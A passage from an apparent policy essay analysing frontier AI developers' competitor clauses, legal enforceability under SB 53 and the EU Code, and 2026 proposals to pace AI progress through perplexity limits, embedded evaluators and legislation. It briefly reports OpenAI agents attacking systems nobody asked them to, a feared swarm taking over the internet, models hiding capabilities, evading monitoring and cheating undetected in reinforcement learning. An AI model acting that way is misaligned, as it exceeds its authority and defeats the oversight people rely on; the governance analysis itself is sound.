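The two rules also give developers different incentives to investigate their rivals. A developer that wants to lower its safeguards under OpenAI's clause has to investigate them, but one that has made Anthropic's promises and would rather not delay has much less reason to, because it might find evidence that requires it to delay. Nothing suggests that Anthropic avoids looking, but its policy does not require a minimum amount of investigation.

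Anthropic hopes that developers will invest in demonstrating their safety to each other, in which case commitments like these could help avoid an unintended race to the bottom. This could work between developers that are already careful. If two developers have strong safeguards, can prove it and have promised to match each other, their promises don't allow either to fall behind. But if both have weak safeguards, they can keep the same promises without improving anything, because neither has strong safeguards for the other to match.

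### When every rival has to be safe

The promise to match careful competitors has another weakness, because it applies only if all the relevant competitors are careful. Suppose there are five, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of having strong safeguards. The chance that all five do is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33

or 33 per cent. So even if most competitors are usually careful, the promise will not apply two times out of three.

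Anthropic also needs strong evidence about each competitor. If it had a 70 per cent chance of getting that evidence for a careful competitor, the chance for each would fall to 56 per cent, and the chance for all five to about 6 per cent.

These figures may be too pessimistic. Anthropic counts only competitors that have a highly capable model or will soon develop one, and there may be only one or two. With two, the chance that both are careful is 64 per cent before adjusting for missing evidence. Developers' safeguards are also not independent. A strict law could make every developer careful at once, which would bring the chance that all five are careful much closer to the chance for one.

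The same arithmetic applies to OpenAI's clause. If there is a 33 per cent chance that all five rivals are careful, there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one is not, and one is enough to trigger the clause. In both documents, the least careful competitor determines which rule applies. If one rival is not careful, OpenAI must still keep the overall risk from rising meaningfully, while the promise in Anthropic's appendix stops applying.

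Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic left out the case he considers most likely, in which Anthropic has no significant lead over a strong competitor with worse safeguards. He presumes that Anthropic would go ahead as long as it thought its safeguards were sufficiently better than the competitor's. Anthropic's November determination makes this gap a practical concern, because the company may soon be in that position if it is about to develop a highly capable model and has rivals close behind it.

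### What holds whatever rivals do

Anthropic still has duties in that case. It has promised to do several things whatever its competitors do:

- Keep its protections against chemical and biological misuse at least as robust as they are now. These include filters that block dangerous requests, controls on who may bypass the filters, and protection of the model weights.
- Publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If it finds that a model used only inside the company poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.
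- Acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the marginal risk is small.
- Get the approval of its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust whenever a comparison with other developers plays a major role in a decision to go ahead.
- Share the full reports with at least 200 employees, protect staff who report violations, and hire an outside party about once a year to check that it followed the policy's main procedures.

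Outside review is also compulsory in the narrow case of a heavily redacted report on a highly capable model.

Most of these duties concern what Anthropic tells people and who must approve its decisions. The protections against chemical and biological misuse are the main exception. None of the duties explicitly requires Anthropic to stop training or withhold a model because the remaining risk is too high. Its promise about the safeguards described in its reports also allows it to depart from them if it tracks and reports noteworthy changes.

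Requiring approval by Anthropic's board and the Trust could be a real obstacle to using marginal risk as an excuse. OpenAI's clause doesn't require such approval, although a board committee oversees its leadership's decisions in general. But the Trust may have less power than its role suggests. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from Anthropic's IPO prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

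Anthropic has been carrying out the parts that outsiders can check. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its assessment of misalignment on eight explicit claims, one of which is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. Because the claims are separate, a reader can dispute one without rejecting the whole report. METR's published disagreement about the threshold also shows that an outside reviewer can contradict the company.

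The company has also met some of its softer goals, which it publishes in a separate roadmap and describes as "not hard commitments". One was to get better at breaking its own safeguards against chemical and biological misuse than the hundreds of outside participants in its bug bounty, which pays people to find weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company reached this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. Anthropic compared an automated attack system with the results of bounties run between April and September.

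Anthropic was only moderately confident of meeting this goal when it set it, so the roadmap includes more than easy tasks. But meeting a research target early costs a company much less than holding back a product, and it is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if safety and sales conflicted.

### Whether these are commitments at all

Mowshowitz agrees with Williams and Freund on most of what the policy contains, but they weigh it differently. Williams and Freund reacted negatively at first, mainly because dropping the pause makes it more likely that Anthropic will deploy models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive as they studied the details.

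Williams and Freund's main reason is that the alternatives were worse. If Anthropic had kept the promise to pause but used its exception whenever the promise became hard to keep, it would have had an incentive to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. They think an openly weaker policy is better than a strict one the company would not follow. They also value the promise to match a rival's better safeguards at comparable cost, and the risk reports, which cover internal models and explain why Anthropic decided to proceed.

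They still think Anthropic could have promised more without waiting for anyone else, such as a minimum level of staff or investment for its safety goals, or board approval for every model above a certain capability level. They also warn that Anthropic is largely "grading its own homework", because it sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

Mowshowitz thinks this last problem undermines the whole policy, which he calls "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Anthropic promises to make a strong argument in some situations, but it also decides whether the argument is strong enough. A company can always convince itself if the decision matters enough. He sees no firm checkpoint that a model has to pass before release. He also worries that Anthropic will not keep itself ready to pause now that it no longer has to.

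The history of the research threshold supports part of his criticism. The old policy required Anthropic to explain in writing how it had reduced the risks of misalignment if a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross that threshold but wrote that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" (Anthropic). Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed both the threshold and the requirement for a written case.

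Anthropic had wider reasons for rewriting its policy, and it did publish a report on Opus 4.6's potential for sabotage, as it had separately promised. But the rewrite removed a requirement just as Anthropic's models were getting close to triggering it. Anthropic could do the same with Appendix A, because its board can still change the policy after consulting the Trust.

In April, Anthropic responded to readers of version 3.0 by adding that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. It also added to Appendix A that it would "strongly consider" pausing to improve safety in cases the appendix does not cover. These additions answer the worry that the policy might discourage caution, but they don't create a duty, since any developer is free to pause, even one with no published policy.

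How Anthropic uses this freedom matters more than the wording. In October, Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that, apart from letting in outside evaluators, the company would slow down only if the whole industry did. A month later, Anthropic announced its delays. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the filters against misuse did not yet meet the standard that more capable models require. Anthropic had also limited its employees' use of a frontier model while it improved its monitoring. Amodei said he might extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January.

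Amodei called these steps voluntary, so they are evidence that Anthropic will sometimes do more than it has promised. The limit on internal use is especially significant because it goes further than withholding a model from customers. But a competitor or government that counted on Anthropic's restraint would be trusting its leaders' judgment, since the policy would have allowed them to decide otherwise.

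### How a condition becomes part of a legal duty

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own published framework. If the framework makes a safeguard conditional, the developer's legal duty to apply it is conditional too.

Suppose Alder writes in its framework that it will not release a model until outside testers have spent a month trying to break the safeguards, but then releases one after two weeks of testing. California's attorney general, who enforces the law, would need to prove little more than the dates to show a violation.

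Suppose Alder had added that it would do this only "if we have strong evidence that all our competitors do the same". The attorney general would also have to show that Alder had such evidence about every competitor. Alder would hold most of the relevant documents, and if it had never investigated its rivals, those documents might not exist.

A clause like OpenAI's would be easier to enforce. If Alder had promised a month of testing unless it had rigorously confirmed that a rival was careless, it would need some record of that confirmation to defend itself. The state is therefore in a stronger position when a developer has to justify an exception than when the developer's duty begins only once it has found certain evidence.

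Some conditions depend on what the company believes. Anthropic's promise to delay while it is in the lead ends when the company no longer believes its lead is significant. Someone trying to enforce that promise would have to show that Anthropic still believed its lead was significant, and proving that a rival was in fact far behind might not be enough.

#### Which document the law covers

Appendix A may not be legally enforceable in this way. Anthropic calls its policy voluntary and says it addresses the definitions in laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has published one such framework, the Frontier Compliance Framework. OpenAI's equivalent is its Frontier Governance Framework.

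There is a practical reason to keep the voluntary policy separate from the compliance document, which is that a single document would have to use two definitions of "catastrophic risk". Anthropic uses the term to mean the most severe harms, such as threats to humanity's existence, while SB 53 covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. But the split also lets a company make ambitious promises in the policy the public reads and narrower ones in the document a court would enforce. A condition in the voluntary policy becomes part of the legal duty only if the compliance document includes or refers to it.

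The voluntary policy could still matter in court. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. A company that described a safeguard it had never intended to use could be breaking that rule, even if the safeguard was in a voluntary document. But an honest statement like "we will strongly consider pausing" would be very hard to challenge.

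#### Changing a framework

SB 53 lets a developer change the safeguards in its framework, but if the change is material, the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic's own rule is slightly stricter, since it requires the company to publish a new version of its policy on or before the day it takes effect.

A competitor clause lets a developer avoid even this explanation. Without such a clause, Alder would have to amend its framework before lowering a safeguard, and would have to justify the amendment publicly. The clause lets it lower the safeguard without changing the text, so the rule on amendments does not apply. The public then learns about the lowered safeguard only if the clause or some other rule requires disclosure. OpenAI's clause requires it, but Google DeepMind's exception for security levels does not.

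New York's RAISE Act also relies on frameworks that developers write themselves. To the extent that the Act holds developers to those frameworks, a condition in a framework will limit the developer's duty in New York just as it does in California. New York can add another enforcer and a second set of fines for much the same commitments.

#### Comparisons under the EU Code of Practice

The EU Code of Practice, by contrast, restricts which models a developer may use for comparison. A developer may do less for a new model, for example by skipping an independent external evaluation, if it can show that the model is at least as safe as a "safe reference model". The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code was published or have been through the Code's full risk assessment. The developer must also know enough about how the reference model works and have no reasonable grounds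 to think its risks are unacceptable.

Alder could not use Birch's unprotected model for this purpose. Birch's carelessness would be a reason to doubt that the model's risks were acceptable, and Alder would probably not know enough about a closed model to make the comparison. Alder could much more easily use one of its own earlier models, which it understands and has already assessed.

The Code is more lenient about protection against theft. Its security commitment does not apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. Like Google DeepMind's exception for security levels, this exemption does not allow a developer to weaken its filters against misuse.

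Developers can also decline to sign the Code. Meta, whose thresholds depend most heavily on what other models can already do, refused in July 2025. It still has to comply with the AI Act, but it must find another way to show that it does.

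## Replacing assumptions about rivals with agreements

Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors has no effect unless Anthropic can tell whether they are careful. It would not have to guess if competitors agreed to be careful and to let someone check. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both proposed such agreements for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

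An agreement between rivals needs four things that an assumption about them does not. If two developers, Alder and Cedar, agreed to stop making their models more capable at a certain point until they could monitor the models reliably, they would need a shared measure of that point. Otherwise, each would decide that its own model had not reached it. They would need a way to check compliance, because either could train a better model in secret. Breaches would need a consequence, or Alder could only find out that Cedar had cheated. They would also need legal permission, since competitors who agree to hold back their products may be breaking antitrust law.

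### The proposals of autumn 2026

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published in September, sets out three steps:

- Every frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress", with government help where the law stands in the way.
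- The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second is the Hugging Face break-in, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked systems nobody had asked them to attack. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

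He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. Researchers can learn much from today's models, so he believes an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. Pacing in his sense means that developers take enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators confirm that they have. It does not mean halting training.

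In a roadmap dated 19 October, Anthropic also set a target of 15 January 2027 for publishing its own framework on the pace of AI development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). It promised to explain why if it decides not to publish. Anthropic reasons that policies against releasing dangerous models may also need to cover the speed of research. A developer can follow every rule about releases and still use an unreleased model to build the next one.

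On 30 November, Amodei followed his first essay with an outline for legislation based on five principles: risk assessment requirements, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI designing and building its successors without people), and pacing the frontier. The first two extend what California and Illinois already require. The last two would be new, because no US law limits how fast a developer may improve its models.

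OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, appeared on the same day. It proposes "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. This is the if-then rule of a safety framework, except that every developer would have the same thresholds.

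### Perplexity as a shared measure

The thresholds in today's frameworks depend on judgments such as how much a model would help a novice build a weapon, and two honest companies can judge the same model differently. Altman and Brockman point instead to perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text. Take a passage of three pieces, and suppose the model gives the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The probability it gives the whole passage is

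1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/64

Because there are three pieces, the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely pieces. A better model that gave each correct piece a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of the perplexity, which is about 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second. They call it pretraining loss when they measure it after pretraining and before reinforcement learning.

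Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed the measure eight days earlier and published OpenAI's figures. He acknowledged that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify publishing them (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

Perplexity has an advantage over the most familiar alternative, the computing power used for training, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish's disclosure that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A limit at that level would not have stopped any of those models.

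Perplexity also shows changes in the speed of progress. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for METR and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. If developers had agreed to stop once their loss had fallen by 0.05, they would have reached that limit in about 27 months at the old rate, but in less than four months at the new one. Whoever sets the limits will therefore have to review them often.

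### Kaplan's objections

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but finds three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

The most serious is that pretraining loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the figures Kaplan uses for OpenAI's models, with scores from an index of general capability:

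| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher. The gap was smaller among Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

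Kaplan next objects that developers can manipulate the number through the way they train and test a model. In the example above, the passage had three pieces and the perplexity was 4. If the developer divided the same passage into six smaller pieces and the model still gave the whole passage a probability of 1/64, the perplexity would be the sixth root of 64, which is 2. A developer that wanted to stay within a limit could use larger pieces to make its model look weaker. Measuring the loss per character would prevent this trick, but not all others.

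*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives a cruder example. A model trained never to produce the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but it would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity would be infinite. Auditors would notice that, but they might find it much harder to tell whether a company that changed its training objective was gaming the measure or trying a new method.

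Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be riskier. One danger is that reinforcement learning also rewards a model that cheats undetected. Larsen and colleagues think existing base models may be good enough for further training to produce a superhuman AI researcher. That researcher could then probably build even smarter systems despite the limit.

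These objections show that a limit on perplexity alone would not be enough, but OpenAI had not asked for that. Pachocki wrote of common limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", and he himself listed the neglect of progress outside pretraining as a problem. Kaplan writes that he is eager to collaborate on shared measures, and he published Anthropic's loss curve in return. He would combine measures of a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

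Each company currently tests its models on its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast the two companies' curves fall but not how high they are. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could pretty easily assemble a common set of texts to test on. Combining several measures is harder. If a developer has to stop only after crossing all of the limits, it can keep going by holding one measure below its limit. If crossing any one limit is enough, the developer may have to stop because of the weakest measure, even when its model is not dangerous.

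### Embedded evaluators

Catching this kind of manipulation requires reading a developer's training code and data, which few outsiders can do now. Amodei therefore calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to pacing. They would check whether a company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how they are trained. He cites the precedent of banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees.

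Larsen and colleagues write that, under a perplexity limit, such people would read the pretraining algorithms and datasets. They might also train a suspect model a little further to bring out abilities the company had deliberately hidden. An ordinary auditor who visits once a year and sees only documents could do neither.

Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that their access will be permanent. But unlike a bank, which cannot remove its supervisors, a company that lets evaluators in voluntarily can also ask them to leave. It may also control their pay and, as METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic showed, what they can tell the public. Anthropic seems to recognize the problem, and has set 15 December 2026 as its target for publishing a proposal on government support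 for evaluators, covering their funding, access and independence.

Evaluators inside one company also cannot tell it what its rivals are doing. If Alder has evaluators and Cedar does not, Cedar can verify that Alder is holding back, but Alder learns nothing about Cedar. This still has some value, because it may make Cedar think Alder is more likely to show restraint. For the two to rely on each other, both need evaluators who are allowed to report at least whether the company they evaluate has crossed the agreed limit.

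### A consequence for breaking the limit

A voluntary limit relies mostly on reputation. If evaluators report that Cedar has crossed it, Cedar may lose staff and customers, and Alder may resume development. The threat of Alder resuming gives Cedar a reason to comply, but if Alder does resume, it restarts the race that the agreement was meant to prevent.

A legal penalty avoids this, provided it is large enough. Imagine that Cedar could earn an extra $2 billion by releasing a model the agreement forbids, and that its chance of being caught is 50 per cent. A fine will deter it only if

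0.5 × fine > $2 billion

so the fine must exceed $4 billion. If embedded evaluators raise the chance of detection to 80 per cent, anything above $2.5 billion will do. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is much too small for this purpose. The EU's maximum of 3 per cent of turnover would come to $3 billion for a company with sales of $100 billion, which is enough with the evaluators but not without them. Neither law enforces a pacing agreement, but the comparison shows how much better checking reduces the penalty needed.

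The temptation to break a limit also grows with time. Under a cap on perplexity, researchers would keep discovering better training methods that their companies could not yet fully use. Larsen and colleagues call this unused progress an "overhang". A company that broke the cap after a year could apply a year's discoveries at once and quickly return to roughly the old trend. Someone outside the agreement could also get those discoveries through theft or a leak.

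Larsen and colleagues still judge the cap worthwhile, because the time gained before the jump is useful and developers might lift the cap gradually. Their preferred version would also restrict the discovery of better pretraining methods. That would reduce the overhang but be much harder to police, since a new method can begin as an idea and a small experiment.

Amodei would also keep lawsuits as a deterrent. In a passage of his November essay quoted by Mowshowitz, he writes that AI companies should remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they comply with AI legislation. A company that stayed below the agreed limit could therefore still be sued. But lawsuits usually come after the harm, and no court could compensate for the worst disasters that pacing is meant to prevent.

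### Why slowing down together may be illegal

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If two AI developers agreed to release nothing new for six months, neither would risk losing customers to the other's next model, and each could keep charging the same price for its current one. The harm to customers would be the same whether the companies wanted to prevent a catastrophe or increase their profits.

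Good intentions are a weak defence against an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had banned competitive bidding among themselves, arguing that such bidding would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already chosen competition, and it did not decide whether the engineers were right about safety. Companies that lose an antitrust case can owe three times the damage they caused.

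*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) raised the question of whether such an agreement would be legal after Anthropic suggested a coordinated, verified pause in June. Amodei accepts that some of the most useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging".

The legal risk is greater if companies promise each other not to train beyond a certain perplexity score, which is an agreement to hold back, than if they only develop a common test for perplexity, which restrains nobody. Kaplan describes Pachocki's idea as one that developers could use individually, by adopting the common limits on their own. This is probably safer than a contract, although a court might infer an agreement from the way competitors respond to each other in public. It is also less reliable, because a company can drop a limit it adopted on its own, as Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

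A statute would remove most of the difficulty, because companies that obey a limit set by Congress are not colluding, and they may lawfully lobby for it together. Amodei's move from an industry agreement in September to draft principles for legislation in November was therefore sensible, though legislation will take longer.

A proposal in the US Senate would instead give developers an antitrust exemption for coordinating on safety. The main argument for an exemption is that legal uncertainty deters even harmless cooperation, because a company's lawyers will advise against a meeting that might lead to a lawsuit. Congress might also agree on an exemption sooner than on a limit, since an exemption would not force anyone to slow down. If developers would hold back when their rivals did, as they say, an exemption may be most of what they need.

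One argument against an antitrust exemption is that a safety delay is hard to tell from a commercial one. To coordinate their pace, companies would have to discuss what they are training and when they plan to release it, and the same information would help them fix prices or divide up customers. An exemption could also let them claim that they were handling the problem and did not need regulation. The exemption would not protect them under European competition law, which applies to American companies that sell in Europe.

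Government supervision would address some of these worries. In 2020 the US government used the Defense Production Act to let makers and distributors of medical supplies coordinate during the pandemic. It protected them from antitrust claims and had officials oversee the arrangement. An exemption for pacing could require an official to approve each limit, allow outsiders to challenge those limits, and expire after a fixed period. Under a broad exemption without these conditions, customers would have to trust companies whose safety frameworks outsiders already find hard to check.

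### Who should set the pace

Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on technology and education, dismissed OpenAI's two principles as a fancy way of saying "there are no limits" in *People must remain in control of the future* (2026). He has a point, because a limit that can move is only as strict as the test for moving it. OpenAI answers that developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before each move, but this does not settle who would judge the demonstration. Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki does not say who would adjudicate perplexity limits, and they support such limits on the assumption that a reasonable third party would do so.

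Some of the companies' own employees want the government involved. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported in July that the workers had asked Washington to help build a plan for a slowdown. The companies' leaders say much the same. Amodei writes that society must have a say in how AI is used, and OpenAI has called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop.

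A company that agrees government should decide can still shape the decision. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, objected in October to a leaked bill that Anthropic had drafted. He thought it would override so much state law that it was not clearly better than passing nothing. In November, Amodei wrote that any federal bill should mainly set minimum standards and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz strongly supports that position.

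Other critics suspect that the leading companies want rules their challengers cannot afford. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* responds to Amodei's June proposal that the government be able to block models that fail independent safety tests. It compares Anthropic to an established drug company designing an approval process too costly for any maker of cheap generic drugs to get through. It also objects to restrictions on open models, which are often the cheapest alternative to Anthropic's.

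Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of hype and regulatory capture. His best answer is that the company has adopted some of the measures itself, including embedded evaluators and its delay in training. But his September essay gives the critics some support by arguing that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This may not reassure rivals who want to take that advantage from Anthropic. OpenAI concedes that competition has benefits, such as giving people choice and helping prevent a concentration of power.

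The accusation fits some proposals better than others. Testing and auditing have fixed costs, which burden small companies more than large ones, so a badly designed requirement could protect incumbents. A limit on capability affects the most advanced companies first and should reduce their technical lead, because others can catch up while they wait. They would keep their customers, data and computing power, but a company that cared only about its lead would be unlikely to choose this kind of rule.

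### Developers who do not sign

Each of these proposals still assumes something about parties outside it. Anthropic's embedded evaluators cover only Anthropic, and Amodei calls on governments to require the same of other frontier companies. If governments do not, the step depends on rivals copying it, which is the same assumption behind the race to the top. The White House Accord asks for similar steps, but only from its six signatories and without legal force.

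Coordination among democracies assumes that developers elsewhere are far enough behind for a slowdown to be safe. Amodei believes the democratic lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and he wants to protect it with export controls and three bills aimed at restraining China, according to Mowshowitz. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind the frontier, which gives a rough idea of the time available. If the leaders stopped at a limit, a developer eight months behind would reach it eight months later if it carried on at the same speed. It might take longer if it had been learning from the leaders' newest models, or less time if somebody leaked methods the leaders hadn't used.

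OpenAI's successive limits rely on a similar lead. OpenAI expects models developed around the world, including open ones, to increasingly approach today's frontier. Unless other developers joined or governments could stop them, a limit that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all respected would therefore only delay dangerous capabilities. The delay would be useful only if the signatories used it to develop better safeguards and defences that work against anyone's model.

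Amodei's proposed legislation would cover more companies than a voluntary agreement, because Congress can bind American companies that would never sign one, and probably foreign companies that sell in the United States. It could do little about models developed abroad and published for anyone to download. For those, he relies on coordination with China. As a first step, the American and Chinese governments have set up a hotline for reporting incidents, which can help them respond to an accident but does not limit what either country builds.

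The most ambitious alternative tries to include as many developers as possible. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the computing power used for training, track AI chips and prohibit dangerous research. Compliance could be measured and checked, and the plan does not rely on the two countries trusting each other. But it assumes that both would agree to it, and the paper warns that new development methods could weaken it. McCandlish's disclosure a year later about how little computing power Anthropic's models need suggests that this worry was reasonable.

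The parties to any agreement also have to decide what happens if an outsider crosses the limit first. If every signatory is then free to continue, the agreement works like a competitor clause, and the least careful developer in the world can end it. If the signatories remain bound, a reckless outsider may pull ahead of them. As a compromise, an independent body could confirm what the outsider had done and release the signatories only as far as they needed to defend against it. The emergency exception in Anthropic's 2023 policy took a similar approach.
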